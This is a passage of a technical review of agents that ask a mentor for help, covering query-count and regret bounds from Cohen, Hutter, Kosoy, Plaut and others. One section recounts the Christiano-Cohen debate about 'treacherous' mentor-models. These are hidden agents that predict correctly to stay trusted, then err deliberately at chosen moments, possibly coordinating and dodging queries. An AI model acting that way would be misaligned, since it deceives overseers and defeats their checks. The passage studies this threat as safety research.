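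The early phase can also last longer when situations arise rarely. If the agent has a 0.0006 chance of asking each time a situation arises, it will first ask at about the 1,667th occasion on average. If the occasions fall at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the step number of the 1,667th occasion has about 500 digits. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly note that when an agent's hypotheses include every computable environment, its confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "all future rewards will be non-negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

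Pessimism also lengthens the early phase. In the online post introducing the agent, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. The increase can be small if the data clearly distinguish the true model from false ones. Suppose the truth and one false model start with equal weights, and each step's data are twice as likely under the truth. The false model then drops out of the plausible set after five steps with β = 0.95 and after 30 with β = 0.999999999.

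### Losses that the comparison leaves out

Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in Hell can still meet the standard set by Corollary 6. Plaut and colleagues object to such guarantees as "defining regret relative to prior errors". Their own measure starts the mentor and the agent from the same state, so the loss from being stuck in Hell counts. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0.01 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven loses 0.99 on every later step, or about 989 over 1,000 steps.

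They are right about what Corollary 6 leaves out. Cohen and colleagues had already conceded much the same point about asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best possible policy from its current position. They write that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally" by that standard. Corollary 6 also does not count any loss in a finite early phase. The agent could do worse than its mentor for a billion steps, whether or not it is in a trap, and still satisfy the corollary. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent has an explicit rate, but their theorem also compares values from the current history, so it does not count the lasting loss from a trap either.

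However, Cohen and Hutter rely on a separate safety theorem, not Corollary 6, to keep their agent out of traps. Under this theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, and entering Hell can be such an event. In the Heaven or Hell problem, such an agent begins by asking the mentor. If the mentor chooses Heaven, Corollary 6 then compares the agent with the mentor from Heaven onwards, a much more meaningful comparison. So the objection shows only that one cannot infer the agent's safety from its performance guarantee, not that the agent is likely to fall into traps.

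The safety theorem may give no useful assurance unless β is extremely close to 1. Corollary 6 does not provide that assurance either, because it would not include the loss if the agent fell into a trap.

The safety theorem also restricts only the agent's own actions. A mentor who is safe when working alone may be less safe when called in halfway through a task. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own design, in which each mentor inherits the results of what others have done. For example, a surgeon might take over an operation that a machine had begun in an unfamiliar way and make a fatal cut. This would not violate Cohen and Hutter's theorem, because the surgeon chose the cut. It would, however, count against the agent by Plaut and colleagues' measure, because the surgeon would have done better operating alone from the start.

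Even together, Corollary 6 and the safety theorem do not bound the total reward the agent loses. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, but the Heaven or Hell argument shows this only for an agent that must choose without help. Plaut and colleagues later proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask a mentor in an environment with traps, under the added assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to what is safe in similar ones.

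## How many queries the agent needs to rule out wrong models of the mentor

Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent's query probability goes to zero, but not how fast. An agent that only copies its mentor has an easier task because it need not learn how the environment works or which plans are best. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a finite bound on how much such an imitator queries its mentor. The bound depends heavily on the prior weight of the true mentor-model, which led to a 2021 debate about whether the number of queries could ever be practical.

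### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the imitator updates the weights of its mentor-models only when it queries the mentor. Its plausible set contains every mentor-model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the plausible set contains the three most probable models when α = 0.05 and all four when α = 0.01. The set never contains more than 1/α models.

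For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability, θ.

Suppose one plausible model predicts that the mentor will turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while another gives each direction 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so the imitator turns left by itself 50% of the time, turns right by itself 30% of the time, and asks the mentor the other 20%. If the second model instead predicted that the mentor would always turn right, the imitator would never turn left by itself and would ask 70% of the time.

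As long as the plausible set contains the true model of the mentor, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the mentor would. It may also take the action after a query, so the action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times its probability under the mentor, which is still zero for anything the mentor would never do.

If the true model is among those the imitator considers (realizability), it stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight (Theorem 2). Designers should therefore set α well below w.

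### The bound on asking

Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole life:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Here E is the average over the randomness in the mentor, the environment and the imitator, θₜ is the query probability at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions.

The cube comes from how the imitator learns. A model that keeps predicting the mentor's choices badly loses weight and eventually drops out of the plausible set, so the total squared error of plausible models on those choices is finite. When the query probability is θ, the plausible models disagree by about θ, and a query adds about θ² to the total. Because the imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, the average addition is about θ³.

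The factor α⁻³ arises because the proof starts with a weighted average of the most probable models. A plausible model may contribute as little as a fraction α of that average, so its error can be about 1/α times the average's error, and its squared error about 1/α² times the average's squared error. There can be up to 1/α such models, which gives the third factor of 1/α.

The bound on cubes implies a bound on the query count. Call the right-hand side of the theorem S. Over T steps, the average of θ³ is at most S/T. The cube of an average is never more than the average of the cubes, so the average of θ is at most (S/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives

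expected query count ≤ S^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If S were 1,000, the imitator would make at most 100,000 queries on average in the first million steps and 10 million in the first billion, so the limit on its average query rate would fall from 10% to 1%.

The same theorem shows that, while the true model is plausible, the imitator's own action probabilities differ from the mentor's by at most θ in total, so the two converge as the imitator's queries die away (Theorem 3). Theorem 5 limits the chance that the imitator brings about an event that would have been unlikely under the mentor, provided that the environment and the mentor do not react to who chose each action. This limit is weak because, as the event becomes less likely under the mentor, the limit for the imitator falls only about as fast as a power of the logarithm.

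The imitator's bound grows with 1/w, whereas the limit on a Bayesian average's errors grows with ln(1/w). Because α must be below w, the factor α⁻³ makes the imitator's bound grow even faster. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe the bound as effectively "quartic" in 1/w, so halving w multiplies S by 16 and the limit on the query count by about 2.5. They do not know whether a better bound is possible.

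### The restaurant experiment

They also tested the imitator on a small problem, in which the mentor chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. For each recommendation, the mentor decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The mentor knows these twelve probabilities by intuition, but the imitator has to consider every combination of them, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, models of the mentor.

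A client quits once the recommendations are 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. A client who insists on a Michelin star will therefore quit the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client ever quit. That is a query on about 1.5% of all steps. Client 1 needs a recommendation on a quarter of steps and clients 2 and 3 on a sixteenth each, for a total of about three eighths. The imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation.

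The imitator learned about the clients at different speeds. In one run, by step 1,000, it had nearly worked out client 1's preferences but was still unsure about client 2's. For client 2, the true model gave one combination of features a probability of 22%, while another plausible model gave it 11%, so the imitator used the lower probability.

A rough calculation accounts for most of the 487 queries that the imitator made. Suppose the imitator must decide whether a client wants a feature with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the truth is 1/3. Each "no" from the mentor halves the odds of the wrong answer, and each "yes" doubles them. The mentor says "no" twice as often as "yes", so the odds halve about once every three queries. They must halve about 46.5 times to fall below 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 140 queries. Three clients would need about 420.

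Now consider what Theorem 1 guarantees for the same problem. There are 17 actions, namely 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If every model has the same prior weight, 1/w is 531,441 and the bound is

S = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Each query probability is at most 1, so the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even without the theorem. The corresponding limit on the query count, about 6 × 10¹⁹, is equally useless. The theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for about its first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Theorem 5 also gives no assurance about an event in the first 32,768 steps unless the event's probability under the mentor is less than one in a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits.

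The bound would still be too large to be useful with a less cautious choice of α. At α = 10⁻⁸, the true model could drop out of the plausible set with a probability of up to about 0.5%, and S would still be about 2 × 10³².

The rough calculation suggests that the query count in this problem grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so squaring α to get 10⁻²⁸ would only about double the count, whereas S would grow by a factor of 10⁴². But this problem is easy, because every query about a client tests all the models' predictions for that client, and the wrong models soon make obvious errors rather than matching the mentor for years and then differing from it on one important day.

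### Wrong models that each err once

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a much harder case in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), an online post about the imitator. Suppose there are N equally probable hypotheses about the mentor, only one of which is right, and the imitator faces N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong hypothesis predicts incorrectly and the rest predict correctly.

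The imitator does not know which decision is the dangerous one. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and it could be the only wrong one or the only right one. Following the majority would work on every decision except the dangerous one, so the imitator has to ask the mentor. It can stop asking after the dangerous decision, because the mentor's answer there eliminates every wrong hypothesis. If that decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator makes about N/2 queries on average and N − 1 at worst. The true hypothesis has prior weight w = 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w.

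Christiano thought the true model's prior weight, w, was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, at least before the imitator had seen any data. If so, even the best possible version of Theorem 1 would allow an absurd number of queries, unless it made further assumptions about the hypotheses. Cohen agreed that no method could beat 1/w in this example and that the theorem's bound was worse than that.

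The example resembles a danger that concerned Christiano. A program that predicts a person well might contain something like an intelligent agent with its own goals. That agent could predict correctly to remain among the plausible models, then make one false prediction when doing so would serve its goals. Christiano and Cohen called such models "treacherous". If many of them each chose a different moment to predict falsely, they would behave much like the wrong hypotheses in the example.

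### Learners that must never be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework, which covers a simpler form of the same problem. An adversary chooses the inputs, and for each one the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and be shown the answer. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the answers contain no noise, the learner can answer whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each answer it is shown then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

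The agent can need far fewer queries than there are possible situations. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two are but wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 customers, there are over a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

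In other cases, a learner can avoid all mistakes only by saying "I don't know" a very large number of times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum describe a problem equivalent to predicting which of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit codes opens a lock. A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, whereas one that always predicts "no" makes only one mistake, after which it knows the code. They also show that the limit of N − 1 cannot be improved if, for every group of two or more surviving hypotheses, there is an input on which exactly one disagrees with the rest. Christiano's hypotheses meet this condition.

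Allowing the learner one mistake greatly reduces how often it must say "I don't know." Suppose there are 531,441 hypotheses, as in the restaurant experiment, but no randomness in the answers. The learner says "I don't know" if at least 729 hypotheses (the square root of 531,441) are in the minority, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 729 hypotheses, so the learner says it at most 729 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 729 hypotheses, and from then on the learner answers only when they all agree. In total, it says "I don't know" at most about 1,458 times, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this limit to about 1,031.

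| Mistakes allowed | Limit on "I don't know" answers with 531,441 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 531,440 |
| 1 | about 1,031 |
| 2 | 243 |
| 3 | 108 |
| 20 | 0 |

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, go further and find the best possible trade-off between mistakes and "I don't know" answers for any set of hypotheses, including infinite ones. They treat learning as a game in which an adversary picks each input to force one or the other. The value of the game is the smallest total of the two that a deterministic learner can guarantee if it may make only a given number of mistakes.

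In an environment with traps, some mistakes are worse than others. The agent's only mistake might be catastrophic, as it would be if the agent followed the majority in Christiano's example.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also show that these results depend on realizability, because a nearly correct hypothesis is not enough to guarantee that a learner is never wrong. If the truth may differ from the nearest hypothesis on up to ten inputs, then for some sets of hypotheses, any learner that stops saying "I don't know" after finitely many steps can be forced into at least ten mistakes.

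Randomness also increases the number of queries needed. Li and colleagues' method outputs "I don't know" 185 times when learning a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. It would need to do so only once if it could observe the probability directly.

### A vote that ignores harmless disagreements

Kosoy replied to Christiano in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* with a rule that lets the agent avoid asking about most disagreements. The rule assumes that designers know ε, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the dangerous hypotheses, and δ, a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The agent can therefore start by discarding any hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.

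In the simplest version, there are two possible actions and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. For each action, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all the surviving hypotheses agree, the agent takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries the mentor.

Suppose ε is 0.001, and the surviving hypotheses give a total weight of 0.4 to one action and 0.3 to the other. The imitator in Theorem 1 might well ask the mentor, but Kosoy's agent acts. The dangerous hypotheses have too little weight to change the result, so the harmless ones must favor the same action. The action may still be a mistake, but Kosoy assumes that a vote among the harmless hypotheses would at least be safe. Kosoy found this assumption plausible but had no formal justification for it.

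When the agent does ask, the vote was close, so the mentor's answer eliminates about half the surviving weight. After about log(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is down to around ε. From then on, each query might eliminate only one hypothesis, but each has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ left. The query count is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 1,010 queries. If the agent had to ask about every disagreement, it might need a million. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is on dangerous hypotheses, so ε is close to 1 and the rule saves no queries.

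Christiano agreed that this settled the question for a mentor who always does the same thing in the same circumstances. With a mentor who acts partly at random, a dangerous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright false prediction. In that case, Christiano expected the number of queries to grow as (ε/δ)², which would be about a million here. Cohen was also wary of assuming that results for predictable mentors would carry over to random ones, because the query probabilities can go to zero and still add up to infinity.

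### How many dangerous rivals the truth has

The ratio ε/δ compares the weight of the dangerous hypotheses with the weight of the true one, and most of the debate was about how large it might be. Cohen thought Christiano's example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that if the first thing the imitator saw was the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the models that started out more probable than the truth would have predicted something else. If each observation eliminates a constant fraction of the rivals, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If that fraction is half, a prior weight of one in a billion would take about 30 observations to overcome.

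This would continue at least until the only serious rivals left were treacherous models, which predict correctly until they choose to err. By then, the true model's weight would be much higher than at the start. Cohen estimated that weight as roughly the ratio of the true model's prior weight to that of the treacherous models, and thought that a number of queries proportional to the inverse of this ratio would not be very bad.

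Christiano was less optimistic. If the models were a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one. One could then pad the shorter program with useless bits in around 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, each of these treacherous models would be at least as probable as the intended one. At one query per second, ruling them out one at a time would take about 4 × 10²² years.

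Cohen doubted that the treacherous model would be shorter, because it has to predict what the mentor would do and also decide when to depart from it. The part that predicts the mentor should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts. A short program could derive a detailed model of a person and then run it. That model would be part of the program but would take much longer to describe directly. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the shortest model that fit the data and would not need the imitator's caution. Cohen agreed and said that this was the most likely case, and that the imitator was meant for the case in which it was wrong.

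They also disagreed about whether treacherous models would spread out their errors. Cohen argued that some moments offer much better opportunities than others, so many of the models would err at the same time and a single query would eliminate them together. Spreading out the errors would use up the mentor's patience, which would help treacherous models in general, but no individual model would gain by erring first. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to query the mentor. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought the models might be able to coordinate.

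Cohen has the stronger argument about safety. If α is low enough to keep the true model in the plausible set, a treacherous prediction leads to a query instead of a catastrophe, however many treacherous models there are. A model that never errs during the imitator's life causes no queries. But if 2¹⁰⁰ models err at different times, the imitator might have to keep asking frequently for as long as it runs. Cohen said the long-run percentage of steps with a query mattered, not the total, but with that many such models the percentage might not fall to a tolerable level within any realistic lifetime. The number of such models depends on how the designers choose the prior, and neither side had a way to measure it. Christiano gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

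A large ratio would also increase the computation the agent needs. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, so an agent that had to check every serious rival could need ε/δ times as much.

### Later bounds with some ordinary inputs

The worst cases above assume that an adversary can choose every input. Later work assumes instead that some inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and that the adversary can insert any number of others among them. The learner may abstain by saying "I don't know". Every mistake counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was drawn at random.

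*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) illustrates why a learner should not abstain every time the models that fit its data disagree. Suppose the learner must work out which numbers between 0 and 1 belong to a set made up of two separate intervals, and ordinary inputs almost never fall in the second one. Any new number might be in that second interval, so a learner that abstained at every disagreement would keep abstaining. A better learner abstains only when the disagreement is substantial, and learns from its occasional mistakes.

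Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, apply this idea by measuring how much uncertainty the surviving hypotheses leave. Their learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so each mistake reduces the uncertainty by a constant factor.

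If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to d × log T, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. With d = 10 and a million steps, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and needlessly abstains at most twice on average. The best earlier result had d² in place of d.

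The learner does worse if it does not know the distribution. Yu and Blanchard showed in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) that it could keep both kinds of error to around T^(3/4) against an adversary who plans every insertion in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduce this to about √(dT) and prove that no learner can improve on both by more than a constant factor. Over a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000.

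These results do not improve Theorem 1. They assume that every input has one right answer, which rules out a mentor who acts partly at random. They also do not penalize abstaining on an inserted input, though an agent that abstained would still take up its mentor's time. And an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs may be more like those chosen by an adversary who adapts to the learner. When the adversary adapts and the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues have nearly tight bounds only for sets of hypotheses with extra structure.

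Even with a predictable mentor, an agent may need many queries if it knows too little about how the mentor's choices in one situation relate to those in another. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries has high regret in the worst case.

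## How many queries are needed when situations never repeat

An agent that keeps returning to the same states can ask about each one until it knows what to do there. In 2019, Kosoy bounded the regret and number of queries of such an agent for environments that may contain traps. But a self-driving car never meets exactly the same traffic twice. Plaut and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that advice about one state carries over to similar ones. Their bounds depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state.

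### When the agent delegates

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning setting, there are finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows how much reward each state brings, but not where its actions lead. It has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies where every action leads and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state.

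Kosoy assumes that the mentor is "ε-sane". Such a mentor never takes an action that reduces the reward available in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it also takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε. The rest of the time, it may choose badly, as long as the agent can recover from the result.

The agent divides its life into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis. It takes a planned action only if every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise, it delegates to the mentor. It also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, η.

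As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, any action that passes this check is safe, because the mentor might take it and the mentor takes only safe actions. The agent need not have seen the mentor take the action in the same state, contrary to Cohen and colleagues' description. If the hypotheses connect two states, a query in one can show which actions are safe in the other.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a state it visits often. Action A is safe but mediocre under both. Under the first hypothesis, action B is better, and the mentor takes it 10% of the time. Under the second, B leads to a trap, and the mentor never takes it. When the agent draws the second hypothesis, it takes A without asking. When it draws the first, it would take B, so it delegates to the mentor instead. If the mentor takes B, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can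 take B from then on. Each time the mentor takes A, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by 10%. With η = 0.001, the agent drops the first hypothesis after 66 such answers and settles for A. If B is actually better, the chance of this is about 0.1%.

Kosoy proves a general bound on the number of queries by measuring how much the agent learns from each one. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N about which hypothesis is true, and each query reduces this on average by at least an amount roughly proportional to ηε. The expected number of queries is therefore at most about ln N/(ηε), provided the agent never discards the true hypothesis. This bound can be very loose. For the two-hypothesis example, its exact version gives about 18,000 queries, but the agent needs at most 66.

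### How the bound grows

Kosoy measures the agent's lifetime by its discount factor, γ. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Its total regret relative to the best possible policy is then at most

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) × H^(3/4),

where C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The query count grows only as H^(1/4), except in the unlikely event that the agent drops the truth. For H = 1,000,000, these powers of H are about 32,000 and 32.

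The exponents come from the choice of η, which shrinks as H^(−1/4). A smaller η makes the agent ask more often before it drops a hypothesis, so the number of queries grows as 1/η, or H^(1/4). The agent drops the true hypothesis with probability at most about ηN, and it could then lose its whole lifetime's reward, a loss that scales with H. Multiplying H by η gives the H^(3/4) in the regret.

Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows as N^(3/2), so doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies it by about 2.8. This is partly because Kosoy first bounds the average regret across the hypotheses and then multiplies by N, in case all the regret falls on one of them. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, the bound exceeds the most the agent could lose until H reaches about 55 million, or about 10¹⁴ with 100 hypotheses.

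Plaut and colleagues describe this bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but that number does not appear in the formula. It can affect the bound through t̄. If the only reward is at the end of a long corridor, a mistake can delay the agent by as many steps as the corridor is long, and making the corridor 16 times longer doubles the bound. The number of states can also affect the bound through N. If each of 20 states has one action that may or may not be a trap, independently of the others, there are 2²⁰ possible environments, and N^(3/2) is about a billion. Kosoy left bounds in terms of the number of states and actions to future work.

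### Why a suboptimal mentor is enough

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward because it uses the mentor to learn which actions are safe and its own planning to choose among them. The mentor does not need to know which action is best. In the example, an agent that has seen the mentor take B once can take it every time, while the mentor still takes it only 10% of the time.

But the mentor must occasionally take the best action, or the agent may be unable to tell that the action is safe. This is why 1/ε appears in the bound. If the mentor in the example took B only 1% of the time, the agent would need up to about 690 queries before it stopped considering B.

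This assumption is weaker than one Kosoy used in an earlier setting, where only the mentor could see the rewards and the mentor's most likely action had to be the optimal one. Kosoy (2017) concedes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that even this weaker assumption is unrealistic for humans. It requires a mentor who can avoid every catastrophe, so it is a poor model of using AI to prevent catastrophes that people cannot. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, mentions a variant in which the agent can prevent such catastrophes.

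One step in the 2017 post's proof discards states the agent cannot reach from its starting point. This step does not discard traps, which are states the agent can reach but cannot leave. Responding to this step in a comment on the post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seemed to apply only where the agent can always get from any state to any other, which would rule out traps.

### Advice that carries over to similar states

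When states never repeat, the agent needs some other way to use old answers. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, so that it is a point in n-dimensional space, and assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take some action in state s′, then taking that action in state s instead of the mentor's own choice for s increases the risk by at most

L × (the distance between s and s′),

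where L is a fixed number. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the state would have to put the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones.

Plaut and colleagues' paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) deals only with avoiding catastrophe. Each step has some probability of passing without a catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The paper defines regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

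Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization, the worst-case regret of any agent with a sublinear query count approaches 1, the largest possible value, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In their proof, the states are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into equal sections. In each section, either action may be the perfectly safe one, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalization. A query reveals the safe action in one section but nothing about the others.

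Suppose an agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, with about 31,600 sections and L = 1. About 97% of the sections never receive a query. The agent has to guess in those sections, so it chooses the wrong action on about 484,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average risk of only about 1 in 126,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive. If the agent made 10,000 queries in 100 million steps, with a million sections, its chance of survival would be about four in a million. Knowing L and every future state in advance would not help the agent.

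Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the agent knows the simple form of the mentor's policy. In their example, the mentor takes action 1 in one short range of situations and action 0 in all others, and any departure from this is fatal. An agent that rarely asks will probably never find that range by asking, and will sooner or later choose the wrong action.

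Their positive results therefore assume local generalization and limit the mentor's possible policies. If the states are "smooth", meaning that no small group of states is too likely to come next, the policies must have a finite VC dimension. Otherwise, they must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. The same limits make learning possible when no mistake is catastrophic.

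### Asking when no similar answer is available

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the agent an ordinary learning program that predicts what the mentor would do. At each step, the program proposes an action. Among the states where the agent asked for help because they were unfamiliar, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that action. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks again and follows the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also makes some queries at random to train the program.

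The agent ignores states in which the mentor did something else, however close they are. If the mentor braked in a very similar state, that is evidence that braking is safe, but not that accelerating is.

Plaut and colleagues use three reductions to prove that this works. Each turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps, one number describes each state, and the mentor's possible policies have a Littlestone dimension of 10. The paper's settings then give a threshold distance of 0.001 and have the agent query at random on about one step in 32.

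The first reduction takes a program designed to receive the mentor's action at every step and gives it only a random sample of those actions. A program that would make at most 10 wrong predictions with full feedback makes at most about 316 on average with feedback on one step in 32, because it may repeat an error about 32 times before a query corrects it.

The second reduction limits the harm from each of these errors. A wrong prediction affects what the agent does only if the mentor took the same action in a state less than 0.001 away. By local generalization, the error then adds at most 0.001 × L to the chance of catastrophe. Over the agent's whole life, 316 such errors add at most about 0.32 × L, or about 3 percentage points if L is 0.1. Because the distance threshold depends on the planned lifetime, this total falls as the lifetime grows. Over 10¹² steps, the agent may make 10,000 errors,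 but each adds at most 0.000001 × L, for a total of at most 0.01 × L.

The third reduction extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment that its actions can change permanently. L now limits how much the probabilities of the next state can differ between the agent's action and the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues treat every such difference as if it could make the agent lose all its remaining reward. Multiplying the total probability of 0.32 × L by a million steps gives a regret of at most about 316,000 × L, plus 316 for rewards the agent loses immediately through its errors. With L = 0.1, the bound is about 32,000. The agent would probably lose much less in practice, since most errors do not have permanent effects.

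On their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues summarize the ICML result as showing that if an agent can learn a set of policies when there is no catastrophic risk, it can also learn them when there is, provided it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. The third reduction adds that the agent can get nearly as much reward as its mentor.

### The price of dimension

In the later paper, the regret and the query count have the same exponent. Both grow at most as

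T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms. This is sublinear for every n, but the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Bound for a million steps, before constants | Lifetime at which the bound falls to 1% of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 20 | 720,000 | 10⁸⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

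Describing the positions and velocities of five cars on a flat road takes twenty numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

The agent needs an earlier answer near every state it might meet. Spacing these answers 0.1 units apart takes about 10 answers along a line of length 1, 100 in a square with sides of that length, and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube. The bound on queries also includes the greatest distance between any two states, raised to the power n, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 10, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024.

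The ICML paper has a larger exponent for queries, (4n+1)/(4n+2), which is the later paper's exponent for twice as many dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, this gives 100,000 queries in a million steps for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10. In return, the bound on added catastrophe risk falls slightly faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)) instead of T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The later paper's general formula allows better settings than the ones it uses. For n = 1 and a million steps, reducing the threshold distance from 0.001 to about 0.00003 would cut the regret bound from 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants, without changing the exponent for queries. For n = 10, a similar adjustment would only cut the regret bound from about 530,000 to 500,000.

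Neither paper shows that an agent must ask this often. The ICML paper's lower bound rules out a sublinear query count for arbitrarily complicated policies, but it does not establish how many queries simple policies require. Traps may not be why high dimensions are so difficult. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the same regret exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can recover from any mistake.

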